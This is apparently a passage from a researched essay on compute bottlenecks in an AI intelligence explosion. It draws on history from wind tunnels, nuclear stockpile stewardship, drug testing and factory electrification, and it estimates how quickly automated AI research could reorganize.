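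If AI researchers got seven times as much progress from each unit of compute, the manufacturing speed ceiling would rise from about 5.7 to 40. Boeing's improvement averaged 8 percent a year, faster than the 2.4 percent for American energy use but far too slow to matter in an intelligence explosion. Having CFD was not enough, either. Garrett dated Boeing's first use of it to about 1976, but the company still tested many wings for the 767 after that. According to Spalart and Venkatakrishnan's *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry* (2016), the method had its first big success with the 737 of the late 1980s.

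By 2016, Boeing's engineers were designing wings with computational fluid dynamics and using the wind tunnel mainly to confirm the result. Simulation works well at cruising speed, when the air flows smoothly past the wing and fairly simple equations describe it. It works less well during take-off and landing, when the flaps are out and the flow can separate from the wing. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan show simulations that overestimated such a wing's maximum lift. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility describes another case, in which Boeing's researchers got three different solutions for the same flight condition and could not tell from the simulation which was right.

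Faster computers would not remove all of these problems. Engineers usually have to approximate the effects of turbulence, and Spalart and Venkatakrishnan doubted that even unlimited computing power would fully solve CFD. The wind tunnel can also be cheaper. Building the model is expensive, but engineers can then measure it under hundreds of conditions, each of which would need a separate simulation. Boeing and its regulators have also been slow to give up physical checks because a mistake that reaches flight testing could force the company to redesign the whole wing.

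### Crash tests

Carmakers have simulated collisions since the 1980s and use the results to choose among designs before they build prototypes. Regulators and safety-rating organizations still crash real cars, partly because they need evidence that does not depend on the manufacturer's simulations.

A physical crash test can also make simulations more useful. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes a test at Sandia National Laboratories in which engineers used rockets to drive a truck loaded with mock nuclear weapons into a barrier. It was the second and last full-scale crash in the programme. The engineers plan to use the data to build a simulation of many other kinds of crash, which would be far too expensive to stage with real trucks.

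### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear explosive tests, about one a week at the height of the Cold War. It stopped abruptly, for political reasons, after a test called Divider in September 1992 and had not resumed by September 2026. Computer simulation was "still emerging" when testing stopped (Sandia Lab News, 2024), and the government did not set up its main simulation programme until 1995.

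Weapons designers had used computers since the 1950s, but fairly simple calculations were enough while a test could confirm the result. Without tests, they needed much more detailed calculations. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016), in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, recall that planners in 1993 wanted, within ten years, computers 10,000 times as fast as the best then available. At the usual rate of progress, a doubling every 18 months, computers would have become only about 100 times as fast in that time. The laboratories reached the target speed in 2005, according to the Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023).

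The planners expected the new programme to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year, about as much as the testing it replaced. Much of the money paid for other physical experiments. At the Nevada site, scientists still compress plutonium with explosives, using too little to start a nuclear explosion. Other laboratories take X-ray images of mock implosions or use lasers to create extreme temperatures and pressures. The B61-12 bomb went through impact, vibration, drop and temperature tests, although its designers relied heavily on simulation. A company in Albuquerque is now building a fusion plant to expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast, according to nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* story.

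The simulations also depend on records of the old tests, which scientists have reanalysed and use to check their models. Experts quoted in Losey (2025) warned that if the United States resumed full testing, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. That would be less of a concern if simulation worked equally well without test data.

Predictions could be badly wrong where past data offered little guidance. The best computer models of the 1990s suggested that a large laser could ignite a fusion reaction in a small capsule of fuel, and the government built the National Ignition Facility in California partly to do this. The facility did not achieve ignition until December 2022, more than ten years after it opened. Reis and colleagues explain that tiny imperfections, including a supporting membrane 110 billionths of a metre thick, disturbed the implosions far more than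 scientists had expected. Experts were also sometimes too pessimistic. Many thought that helium bubbles would merge into voids and weaken ageing plutonium, but studies of old and artificially aged samples found none.

Every year since the programme began, the responsible officials have certified that the weapons remain safe and would work. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, since nobody has exploded one, and Reis led the team that designed the programme. For most of its history, the programme has also maintained weapons close to designs that earlier scientists had tested. An AI laboratory would need its approximations to work for new methods, which is harder. The weapons laboratories are only now beginning to face this problem, as they start designing substantially new weapons.

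### Proteins and drug safety

Protein structure prediction is perhaps the best-known case of computation replacing laboratory work. Determining a protein's three-dimensional shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts many shapes almost as accurately as experiments measure them. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 experimentally determined structures, and by 2022 had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Experimenters still determine thousands of structures a year, because AlphaFold is less reliable for some proteins, especially those that change shape.

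Predicting whether a drug is safe is much harder, because safety depends on how the drug affects the whole body over time. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to reduce animal testing, starting with monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs made from immune system proteins. The Scientist's *Is This the End of Animal Testing?* quotes the plan's goal of making animal safety studies "the exception rather than the norm" within three to five years. The replacements include computer models and tests on human cells, some of which use small devices that imitate an organ.

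FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reports on the first year. The main immediate change was draft guidance that companies can often skip six-month studies of antibodies in primates if they combine a three-month study with other evidence of safety. The agency expects this to spare hundreds of primates a year. But it can't yet measure the total effect, because it still has to build a system for tracking how many animals companies use.

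Simulation accounts for only part of this reduction. Shorter studies and better use of existing evidence also spare animals. Of the alternative methods that companies submitted over 15 years, 49 percent used computers and 44 percent used cells or tissue. Validated alternatives exist for allergic skin reactions and for impurities that cause mutations, but not for long-term toxicity or harm to a developing fetus. A rule that FDA (2026) announced in September lets companies use non-animal methods where appropriate, without banning animal studies or lowering the standard of evidence.

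The savings are also small compared with the cost of a new drug. A typical antibody programme uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, or about $7 million in total. Developing the drug costs $650 million to $750 million, so eliminating the primates would save only about one percent. Human trials, which the animal studies were meant to approximate, would still be needed.

Animal tests sometimes predict human reactions poorly. In 2006, researchers gave the antibody TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers after monkeys had tolerated up to 500 times the planned dose. All six suffered life-threatening immune reactions, because the drug's target works differently in people. Researchers later developed tests on human blood and immune cells that can predict such reactions. Replacing a costly experiment with a cheaper one can therefore improve accuracy if the old experiment was an imperfect substitute for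 testing in people.

### Why screening changes first

Simulation has worked best where engineers know the governing equations and can solve them with a practical amount of computing, as with airflow over a wing at cruising speed, or where experimenters have already collected a great deal of data, as with proteins. For long-term toxicity, researchers have neither equations they can solve this way nor that much data.

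Even when both conditions hold, simulation usually replaces physical tests in screening before it replaces them in final validation. If a simulation wrongly favours a poor wing during screening, the wind tunnel will probably expose the mistake. If engineers relied on the same simulation for the final check, the wing could end up on passenger planes. Screening also involves many more candidates, so simulating it saves more tests. Garrett hoped to cut the number of wings tested from 11 to two or three, but did not expect Boeing ever to eliminate wind tunnels or flight tests.

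Cheaper screening encourages engineers to try more designs. Slides from Boeing (2008) show CFD runs rising 60-fold while the number of wings tested fell. Boeing got faster and more efficient aircraft from the extra work, but a lower cost per trial does not guarantee a lower total cost. If trials become half as expensive and researchers run three times as many, they spend 50 percent more.

### Saving laboratories and saving compute

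Boeing reduced its need for wind tunnels partly by increasing its use of high-performance computing, which grew almost 90-fold between 1996 and 2005, according to Garrett's figures. The weapons laboratories similarly used more computing power when they gave up nuclear tests. In both cases, experiments were scarce and computing power was rapidly getting cheaper.

Automated researchers could make the same exchange in fields that depend on physical experiments. Robots can practise in simulation, engineers can test a chip design before paying a factory to make it, and biologists can screen molecules before synthesizing them. Abundant cognitive labour would help build and check the simulators. But all this work needs compute, which would be scarce in a software intelligence explosion.

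An AI training experiment is already a computation, so an exact simulation of it would carry out the same calculations and save no compute. Only an approximation that uses less compute helps, such as a small training run or a language model's prediction of the result, and it still runs on the same stock of chips.

Boeing's numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a laboratory has 77 ideas, screens them all with an approximation, and then tests the best 11 in full. Its total use of compute, measured in full experiments, is

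total = N · a + 11

N is the number of ideas screened, and a is the fraction of a full experiment's compute that one approximation uses. Testing all 77 ideas directly would take 77 units. The last column of the table assumes that the laboratory considers 60 times as many ideas because screening takes little compute.

| Compute for each approximation | Total with 77 ideas | Total with 4,620 ideas |
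|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 11 |
| 0.1% of a full experiment | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| 1% | 11.8 | 57 |
| 10% | 18.7 | 473 |
| 100% (an exact simulation) | 88 | 4,631 |

The first row describes Boeing's position if wind tunnels are the only scarce resource, because simulations use no wind tunnel time. An AI laboratory is in one of the other rows. If each approximation takes one percent of what a full experiment takes, the laboratory still gets most of the sevenfold saving when it screens 77 ideas. If it screens 4,620 ideas, it loses about 70 percent of that saving, although the 11 finalists will probably be better.

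Wind tunnel tests only approximate real flight, and AI researchers use small training runs to approximate large ones in much the same way. The model in the tunnel is usually much smaller than the aircraft, so engineers have to correct the results for its size. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan point out that tunnel errors have stayed stable for so long that engineers know how to extrapolate to real flight. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) has no comparable record because it changes from year to year. Automated researchers who kept changing their training methods would likewise lack a stable record for extrapolating from small runs to large ones.

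Physicists know the equations that govern turbulent flow, but solving them in full detail for an airliner takes too much computing power, so engineers rely on approximations. AI researchers likewise know exactly what calculations a training run involves, and want a shortcut to the result. In 2016, despite decades of work on turbulence, Spalart and Venkatakrishnan had low expectations of a breakthrough. More thought does not always produce a good shortcut, though automated researchers could put far more of it into the search than people have.

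### Working out neural networks in the head

In his note for Forethought, Davidson uses a toy example in which unlimited AI systems do a neural network's arithmetic by reasoning. He concludes from it that the CES formula with ρ below zero must fail in the absolute limit. He tentatively credits the example to Greenblatt.

A fixed stock of chips would set no absolute ceiling on research, because people with pencils could in principle carry out any training run without chips, though extremely slowly. A very small training experiment might take 10¹⁸ calculations, which an H100 chip working at full speed completes in about 17 minutes. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation every ten seconds without a break, they would need about 40 years.

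Automated researchers do need chips. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 performs about 74 billion calculations to write one token, roughly two for each of its 37 billion active parameters. If working out one multiplication takes 14 tokens, the model performs about a trillion calculations to do it. At that rate, a million H100s would take more than 30 years to finish the 17-minute experiment.

A simple formula shows why adding more automated researchers would not help. Suppose a laboratory has a stock of compute S and uses a share s of it for mental arithmetic. The amount of experimental calculation it can do is

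(1 − s) · S + ε · s · S

Here ε is the number of experimental calculations the researchers complete per calculation used in their own thinking, about one trillionth in the example. Better software could raise ε, but not above 1, because a system that reproduces every step of an experiment by reasoning has to do the experiment's calculations as well as the reasoning. Moving chips from experiments to mental arithmetic therefore reduces the total number of experimental calculations the laboratory completes.

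The thought experiment shows that cognitive labour could in principle replace compute if the two were separate resources. When the stock of chips is fixed, automated researchers and experiments share it, so reasoning saves compute only when it reaches a result without repeating the experiment's calculation. For example, an automated researcher might prove that two training methods always produce the same model, in which case the laboratory would never need to compare them by experiment at any scale.

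## How long factories took to reorganize for electricity

Most ways of saving compute would require a laboratory to change how it works, and such changes can take much longer than the inventions behind them. The best-known example is the electrification of American factories. Manufacturers began using electric motors in the 1880s, but the largest productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after many of them had redesigned their factories. The economist Paul David popularized this example in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he used the example to explain the Solow paradox, the puzzle that companies had bought many computers with little visible effect on productivity.

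### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical steam factory, one large engine drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room.

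The first factories to use electricity replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver, but the work inside stayed the same.

In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding proposed dividing machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, was an early user of this system, known as group drive, with 43 motors. Manufacturers could put related machines in one workshop and switch off a group they didn't need. They typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal.

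The last step, unit drive, gave each machine its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could move materials through the space that shafts and belts had filled. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. Engineers were already debating unit drive in 1895, but it became the most common system only around the 1920s. In 1926, a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses.

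### What cheap power was worth

Cheaper power could save little in a factory with the old layout. Devine estimates that driving the machines accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, probably about a twentieth, so even free power would have cut costs by only about 5 percent. But manufacturers who switched to unit drive often reported 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Those reports come from engineering meetings around 1900, where enthusiasts were probably overrepresented, so the typical gain may have been smaller. Even so, the contrast resembles the one between short-run and long-run substitution, because more power was of little use until factories adopted the new technique.

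An abundant input does not always lead to a redesign, though. Devine points out that when manufacturers moved from water to steam earlier in the nineteenth century, they kept their shafts and belts and made no comparable changes to their factories. The later redesign depended on being able to deliver electricity by wire in small amounts, wherever and whenever a machine needed it. Electrification is good evidence that the gains from an abundant input can be delayed until production is redesigned, but it does not show that redesign can remove every bottleneck. Economists remember this case partly because the redesign worked.

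### The surge of the 1920s

The table's figures come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a longer report on the same research.

| Year | Electric share of power capacity for driving machines | Output per hour of labour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
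| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share of capacity doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12 percent. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72 percent, and output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, rose by about half. The electric shares somewhat overstate how much of the work motors did, because a motor on each machine has to meet that machine's peak demand. The combined capacity of individual motors was often five to seven times that of a single motor that could drive the same group of machines.

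David and Wright measure productivity as output relative to labour and capital together. By this measure, manufacturing productivity grew 0.2 percent a year in the 1910s and 5.3 percent a year in the 1920s. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a series of unrelated inventions.

Electricity was probably not the only common cause of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages relative to prices were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring and kept workers longer. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites earlier estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing.

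A fivefold gain in progress per unit of compute would raise the manufacturing speed ceiling to 30. Even with all these causes, output per unit of capital rose far less than fivefold in the 1920s.

### Why manufacturers waited

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to factories that still worked well enough to be worth running. Devine's figures on power capacity support this explanation. Between 1909 and 1919, manufacturers' capacity in steam engines that drove machines directly fell by only 4 percent. The electric share doubled because all the net growth in capacity was electric. Manufacturers did not retire the old engines in large numbers until the 1920s, when they cut that capacity by 40 percent.

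Damron found the same pattern in records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina. Only 5 percent of the mills used electricity in 1905, but 83 percent did by 1926. New mills adopted it first, and after 1915 nearly all of them opened with electric power. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 opened without it, and three of those had bought an old factory. Water-powered mills switched more slowly than steam-powered ones, probably because water power cost so little once the equipment was in place.

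A full redesign often required a new building, and even without one, unit drive usually cost more to install than group drive. A 1923 study of Japanese spinning mills put the difference at 10 to 27 percent. Access to money therefore mattered. In North Carolina, factories owned by corporations were more likely to use electricity than those owned by individuals or partnerships, mainly because corporations had more capital.

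Electricity also had to become cheap and widely available. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought it from utilities for 57 percent. According to David and Wright, electrification gained real momentum after 1914, when the price of utility power fell substantially.

Few manufacturers knew how to use the new system well, and machine makers were slow to adapt to it. Most machine tools still had pulleys for belts in 1901. In 1904 an engineer called for the tools to be completely redesigned around the motor, but a 1928 textbook described this as only a trend. Utilities supplied some of the missing expertise. In 1905 Detroit Edison began lending motors to manufacturers and sending engineers to install them free of charge.

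Manufacturers learned the rest by trial, and this cause of delay is the most likely to apply to AI research as well. Britain and Japan could skip some of these trials because American companies had already run them. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan's transition was more complete than America's by 1930. The speed of these followers is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a leader can reorganize.

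### Was reorganization really the obstacle?

In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) challenge the idea that factories were slow to reorganize. They argue that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable electricity, and that manufacturers with cheap power adapted quickly.

Fiszbein and colleagues studied industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Before long-distance transmission, factories near a hydroelectric plant had the best access to cheap electricity, and industries that used a lot of power had the most to gain from it. They therefore compared productivity growth in these industries with that of others in the same county, and checked whether the gap was larger in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. It was 4 percent larger by 1900 and about 11 percent larger by 1920, then stayed about the same. When they ignored location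 and compared only industries, as earlier researchers had mostly done, the gains did not appear until 1930.

The factories with cheap power also seem to have changed how they worked. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival they had more capital per worker, fewer craftsmen and a wider variety of occupations. Early redesign was possible in individual cases. For example, the US Government Printing Office switched to electric power in 1895 and fitted 40 more presses into the same building once it no longer needed shafts.

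This is strong evidence that the national delay exaggerates how long a well-placed factory needed. It is weaker evidence that reorganization was quick, because Fiszbein and colleagues did not observe factory layouts. The productivity gap also nearly tripled between 1900 and 1920, so even places with cheap power took two decades to get the full benefit, although further falls in price may explain part of the increase.

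Damron's study of mills suggests that the gains depended on how fully a mill electrified. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water did no better. The fully electric mills may have been better in other ways, such as being newer, but when Damron followed the same mills over time, switching to electricity still raised output per worker by about 10 percent. Extra machines and power explained little of this gain, and he found no sign that the mills had moved to better products or added night shifts. He concludes that they had rearranged their machines, though he could not observe this directly.

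A gain of 10 percent from switching to electricity is far too small to explain the 72 percent rise in output per hour in the 1920s. If a quarter of American manufacturing switched during the decade and gained that much, overall output per hour would have risen by about 2.5 percent. Unless other industries gained far more than cotton mills, most of the rise must have come from further changes in factories that already had electricity, or from causes such as new management methods and the change in the labour market. Further changes in electrified factories would fit David's account, in which the redesign came long after the motor.

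### The productivity J-curve

A company that reorganizes may become less productive before it becomes more productive. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, explains that during such a transition companies spend money on experiments, some of which fail, while their old equipment loses value. He thought a change on the scale of electrification typically takes decades.

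Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later developed a related idea about how statisticians count this kind of investment in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the factory instead. Output falls to 90 units a day with the same workforce, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The company has exchanged ten units a day for a new design, but official statistics seldom count such a design as output.

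If the new layout then lets the 100 workers make 120 units, measured productivity jumps by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2. This overstates the improvement, because the statistics leave out the earlier investment that made it possible. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be about 16 percent above the official figure if the hidden investment that accompanies computer hardware and software were counted.

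Electrification cannot explain most of the fall in output per unit of capital before 1919, although the fall looks like the first part of such a curve. Output per unit of capital fell most steeply between 1879 and 1889, when factories had almost no electric motors.

### Car plants in 1942

American carmakers reorganized much faster during the Second World War. They had built more than three million cars in 1941. In early 1942, the government ordered them to stop making civilian cars, and the last ones left the assembly lines that February. Cadillac delivered its first light tank about two months later. Carmakers went on to produce large quantities of aircraft, engines, trucks and guns.

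The most important cause of delay in electrification was that existing factories were still worth running in the old way. The order removed that cause for car plants, because they could no longer sell cars. The government also paid for many of the new factories and machines and guaranteed to buy what they made, so companies did not have to wait for capital or customers. The companies already employed thousands of engineers and toolmakers who understood mass production, and some had been preparing for military work since 1940.

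The carmakers also had less to invent than the manufacturers who electrified. Cadillac's tank used the company's own car engines and transmissions, and the carmakers mostly applied production methods they already knew to weapons that others had designed. Less familiar work took them longer. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and finished the first complete aircraft in September 1942, but did not reach about one bomber an hour until 1944.

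Reorganizing quickly also had a downside. The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, as companies struggled with unfamiliar products and shortages of materials. Weapons output still grew enormously, because the government cared more about quantity and speed than about cost, and could move workers and materials from civilian production. An AI company could similarly move chips to a new research method, but getting less progress from each chip would matter more if it had no more chips to add.

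## How fast automated researchers could reorganize their work

Manufacturers took decades to reorganize around electricity, while carmakers took months to switch to making weapons in 1942. Davidson suggests AI research could reorganize in "days or weeks", which would be far quicker than either. He bases this on how fast automated researchers could think, but at several steps they would still have to wait for experiments, hardware or people.

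### From noticing the shortage to spreading the new method

Suppose a laboratory wants to replace some of its medium-sized experiments with smaller ones.

| Step | What sets the pace | Experience in past industries |
|---|---|---|
| Notice which input is scarce | thinking speed | inventors reacted quickly to energy prices |
| Devise a new workflow | thinking speed, if old results contain the answer | few manufacturers knew how to use electric motors well |
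| Write the tools | thinking speed | machine makers were slow to redesign their products |
| Try the workflow on real projects | compute and elapsed time | manufacturers had to learn by trial |
| Learn whether cheap results hold at full scale | compute and elapsed time | aircraft makers still needed wind tunnels and flight tests |
| Spread the workflow | human approval and hardware | old factories were still worth running |

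A laboratory can see from its job queue that chips are scarce, and it can decide which jobs to drop without running new experiments. An AI system may still misjudge which resources it has plenty of. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied ran experiments that were too small, yet finished with more than half of their reasoning budgets unused.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Fifteen expected coming up with new ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out. Two thought the hard part was identifying the good ideas, because AI systems can easily generate many. If telling good ideas from bad ones takes experiments, thinking faster helps less with devising a workflow than the table suggests.

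How long it takes to test a new workflow depends on the experiments involved. Karpathy's agent found a useful change in about one of every 35 trials. Suppose a new workflow would double that rate. If the laboratory ran 350 trials of each workflow, it could expect 10 useful changes from the old one and 20 from the new one, and the new one would produce more about 96 percent of the time. Karpathy's agent ran 700 small trials in two days. If each trial instead used a tenth of the laboratory's chips for a day, 700 trials would take ten weeks, however fast the researchers thought.

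Results also have to hold at full scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. But their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and more thought about the small models could not have made it certain to transfer.

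Some changes can be tested without a new large run. If automated researchers find a better formula for extrapolating from small runs, they can check it against large runs that the laboratory has already finished. A new training method hasn't been used in any of those runs, so the laboratory has to train a model with it.

A company can copy a working method to all its automated researchers at once, but its hardware is harder to change because companies build clusters for a particular mix of work. Large training runs need fast links between thousands of chips, which small experiments hardly use, while AI systems that reason at length depend heavily on fast memory. If the mix changed, the company could still use its old chips, though less efficiently, and new chips take years to design and manufacture. Manufacturers with steam-powered factories had a more severe form of this problem.

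Human review may also slow the reorganization. Anthropic expects it to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as AI systems write it. The company already uses an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A company could choose to remove this delay, unlike one caused by a shortage of chips, by handing over more of the checking to AI, but doing so at that level of reliability would be a considerable risk.

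### A time budget

In this illustrative example, a new way of doing research takes people 26 weeks of thinking and coding, followed by 6 weeks of small tests and a 13-week large training run. If researchers think s times as fast, the total is

weeks needed = 26/s + 6 + 13

| Thinking speed | With the large run | Without the large run |
|---|---|---|
| human speed | 45 weeks | 32 weeks |
| 10 times faster | 21.6 weeks | 8.6 weeks |
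| 50 times faster | 19.5 weeks | 6.5 weeks |
| unlimited | 19 weeks | 6 weeks |

Thinking 50 times faster makes the full process only 2.3 times as fast, and infinitely fast thinking would save only another half a week. Skipping the large run saves 13 weeks. Human approval would add time to every row in the same way. If managers took a week to approve each of three stages, the 6.5 weeks would become 9.5.

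The laboratory could shorten the process by having researchers think while tests are running, but the process would take longer if a failed test sent them back to an earlier step. The laboratory could also give one test more chips, but if its stock of chips is fixed, that leaves fewer for the other tests.

The stock of chips would keep growing in the meantime. If it quadrupled every year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's recently did, it would grow by 19 percent in 6.5 weeks and 68 percent in 19.5 weeks. Over the original 45 weeks it would more than triple, so waiting for more chips would be an alternative to a slow reorganization.

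### Can research reorganize in "days or weeks"?

The budget assumes that faster researchers need as many tests as people do. Davidson argues that automated researchers would also be smarter. His Forethought note cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's top employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. If the researchers in the example needed a sixth as many small tests, those tests would take one week instead of six. The whole process would then take about a week and a half without a large run, which is within Davidson's range, but still 14.5 weeks with one. The survey only weakly supports that reduction in tests, because it had eight respondents and they guessed about overall progress rather than the number of tests.

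There is also direct evidence that AI systems can find some compute savings quickly. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could make it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The models have a fixed goal and can time each attempt. Gains of this size are unlikely in a company's own training code, which probably has much less waste to remove.

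The main objection to "days or weeks" is that finding ways to save compute takes compute. How much this slows a reorganization depends on whether each success reduces the compute needed for the next round of tests. Suppose the laboratory doubles its progress per unit of compute three times, an eightfold gain that would raise the manufacturing speed ceiling from 5.7 to about 45. The automated researchers think 50 times faster than people, so each round takes about half a week of thinking. The first round of tests takes six weeks.

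| Weeks needed for three doublings | No large run | One large run at the end | A large run after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling halves the length of the next round of tests | 12 | 25 | 51 |
| Each round also needs twice as many tests as the last | 20 | 33 | 59 |

In the top row, the rounds of tests take 6, 3 and 1.5 weeks. In the bottom row, every round takes 6 weeks because ideas get harder to find, which cancels the savings. The entries in the right-hand column are close to a year or longer, by which time a laboratory adding chips at OpenAI's recent pace would have about four times as many anyway.

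A laboratory could save some of this time by trying the new method in a model it already planned to train. It would still have to wait for that run to finish, and if the method failed, it could spoil an expensive model.

A timescale of "days" therefore seems plausible for changes that need only new software and reanalysis of old results, and "weeks" for methods that can be evaluated in small tests. Davidson's claim is much harder to defend for methods whose value appears only in large runs, and these methods matter most if research depends on near-frontier experiments.

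### How quickly AI systems already write tools

The clearest evidence of rapid reorganization comes from software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program for building and running JavaScript applications, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he had early access to Claude Fable 5.

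Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began using the new version on 17 June, and by Sumner's account hardly anyone noticed. For other users, the new version was still only a preview on 19 July, when Willison (2026) found that Bun's latest ordinary release dated from 12 May. Writing the program took less time than the cautious steps that followed. A translation is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program defines what the new one should do, whereas a laboratory inventing a new research workflow has no finished version to copy.

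Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic added to its own software before February 2025, and more than 80 percent by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Some of this was work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, work the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

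### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Research includes planning, reading results and talking to colleagues as well as coding, so an engineer who produces eight times as much code does less than eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, estimated how much the extra code was worth. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI did not speed up the rest of their work.

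The calculation uses a CES function whose two inputs are coding and everything else a researcher does. Here σ measures how well one kind of work replaces the other, and has nothing to do with how well cognitive labour replaces compute. If researchers divide their time in the best way, the equations are

U = [β · g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

U is researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total output rises. M is the factor by which the amount of code rises, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is the factor by which AI raises the amount of code written per hour. When σ is 1, the result simplifies to U = M^β. If β is 0.5, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83.

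| σ between coding and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If AI leads researchers to produce about eight times as much code, uplift hardly depends on whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes, because two effects nearly cancel. When the two are complements, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so AI must have made each hour of coding enormously more productive to reach that output, and researchers have much more time for other work. When they are substitutes, researchers spend more hours coding, so AI must have made each hour only moderately more productive, but researchers can use the extra code more fully. METR's *Uplift is insensitive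 to σ, assuming ~8× code output* illustrates this with an interactive chart.

The cancellation is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of a small change in σ on the logarithm of uplift is approximately

change in ln U = β(1 − β) · [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] · (change in σ)

The bracket is zero when M equals e², about 7.4, so it is close to zero at eight times the code. With 50 times the code, raising σ by 0.1 would raise the estimated uplift by about 9 percent, compared with 0.2 percent at the current eight times.

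The data also rule out the most extreme bottleneck within a researcher's own work, where σ is zero and researchers could at most double their code output because they would have no use for more. Kwa doubts that coding has become more than 23 times as fast or that Anthropic's researchers now spend less than 17 percent of their time on it, so he concludes σ is at least 0.5. This shows that researchers have found uses for much more code, but not whether they could find uses for much more thinking on the same chips.

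Kwa expects the true uplift to be around 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, his estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI systems may also write more lines to do the same job. In an early 2025 trial, open-source developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Correcting for this as well, using a middling value of 1.83, lowers the uplift to about 2. Any help AI gives with planning or interpreting results would raise it.

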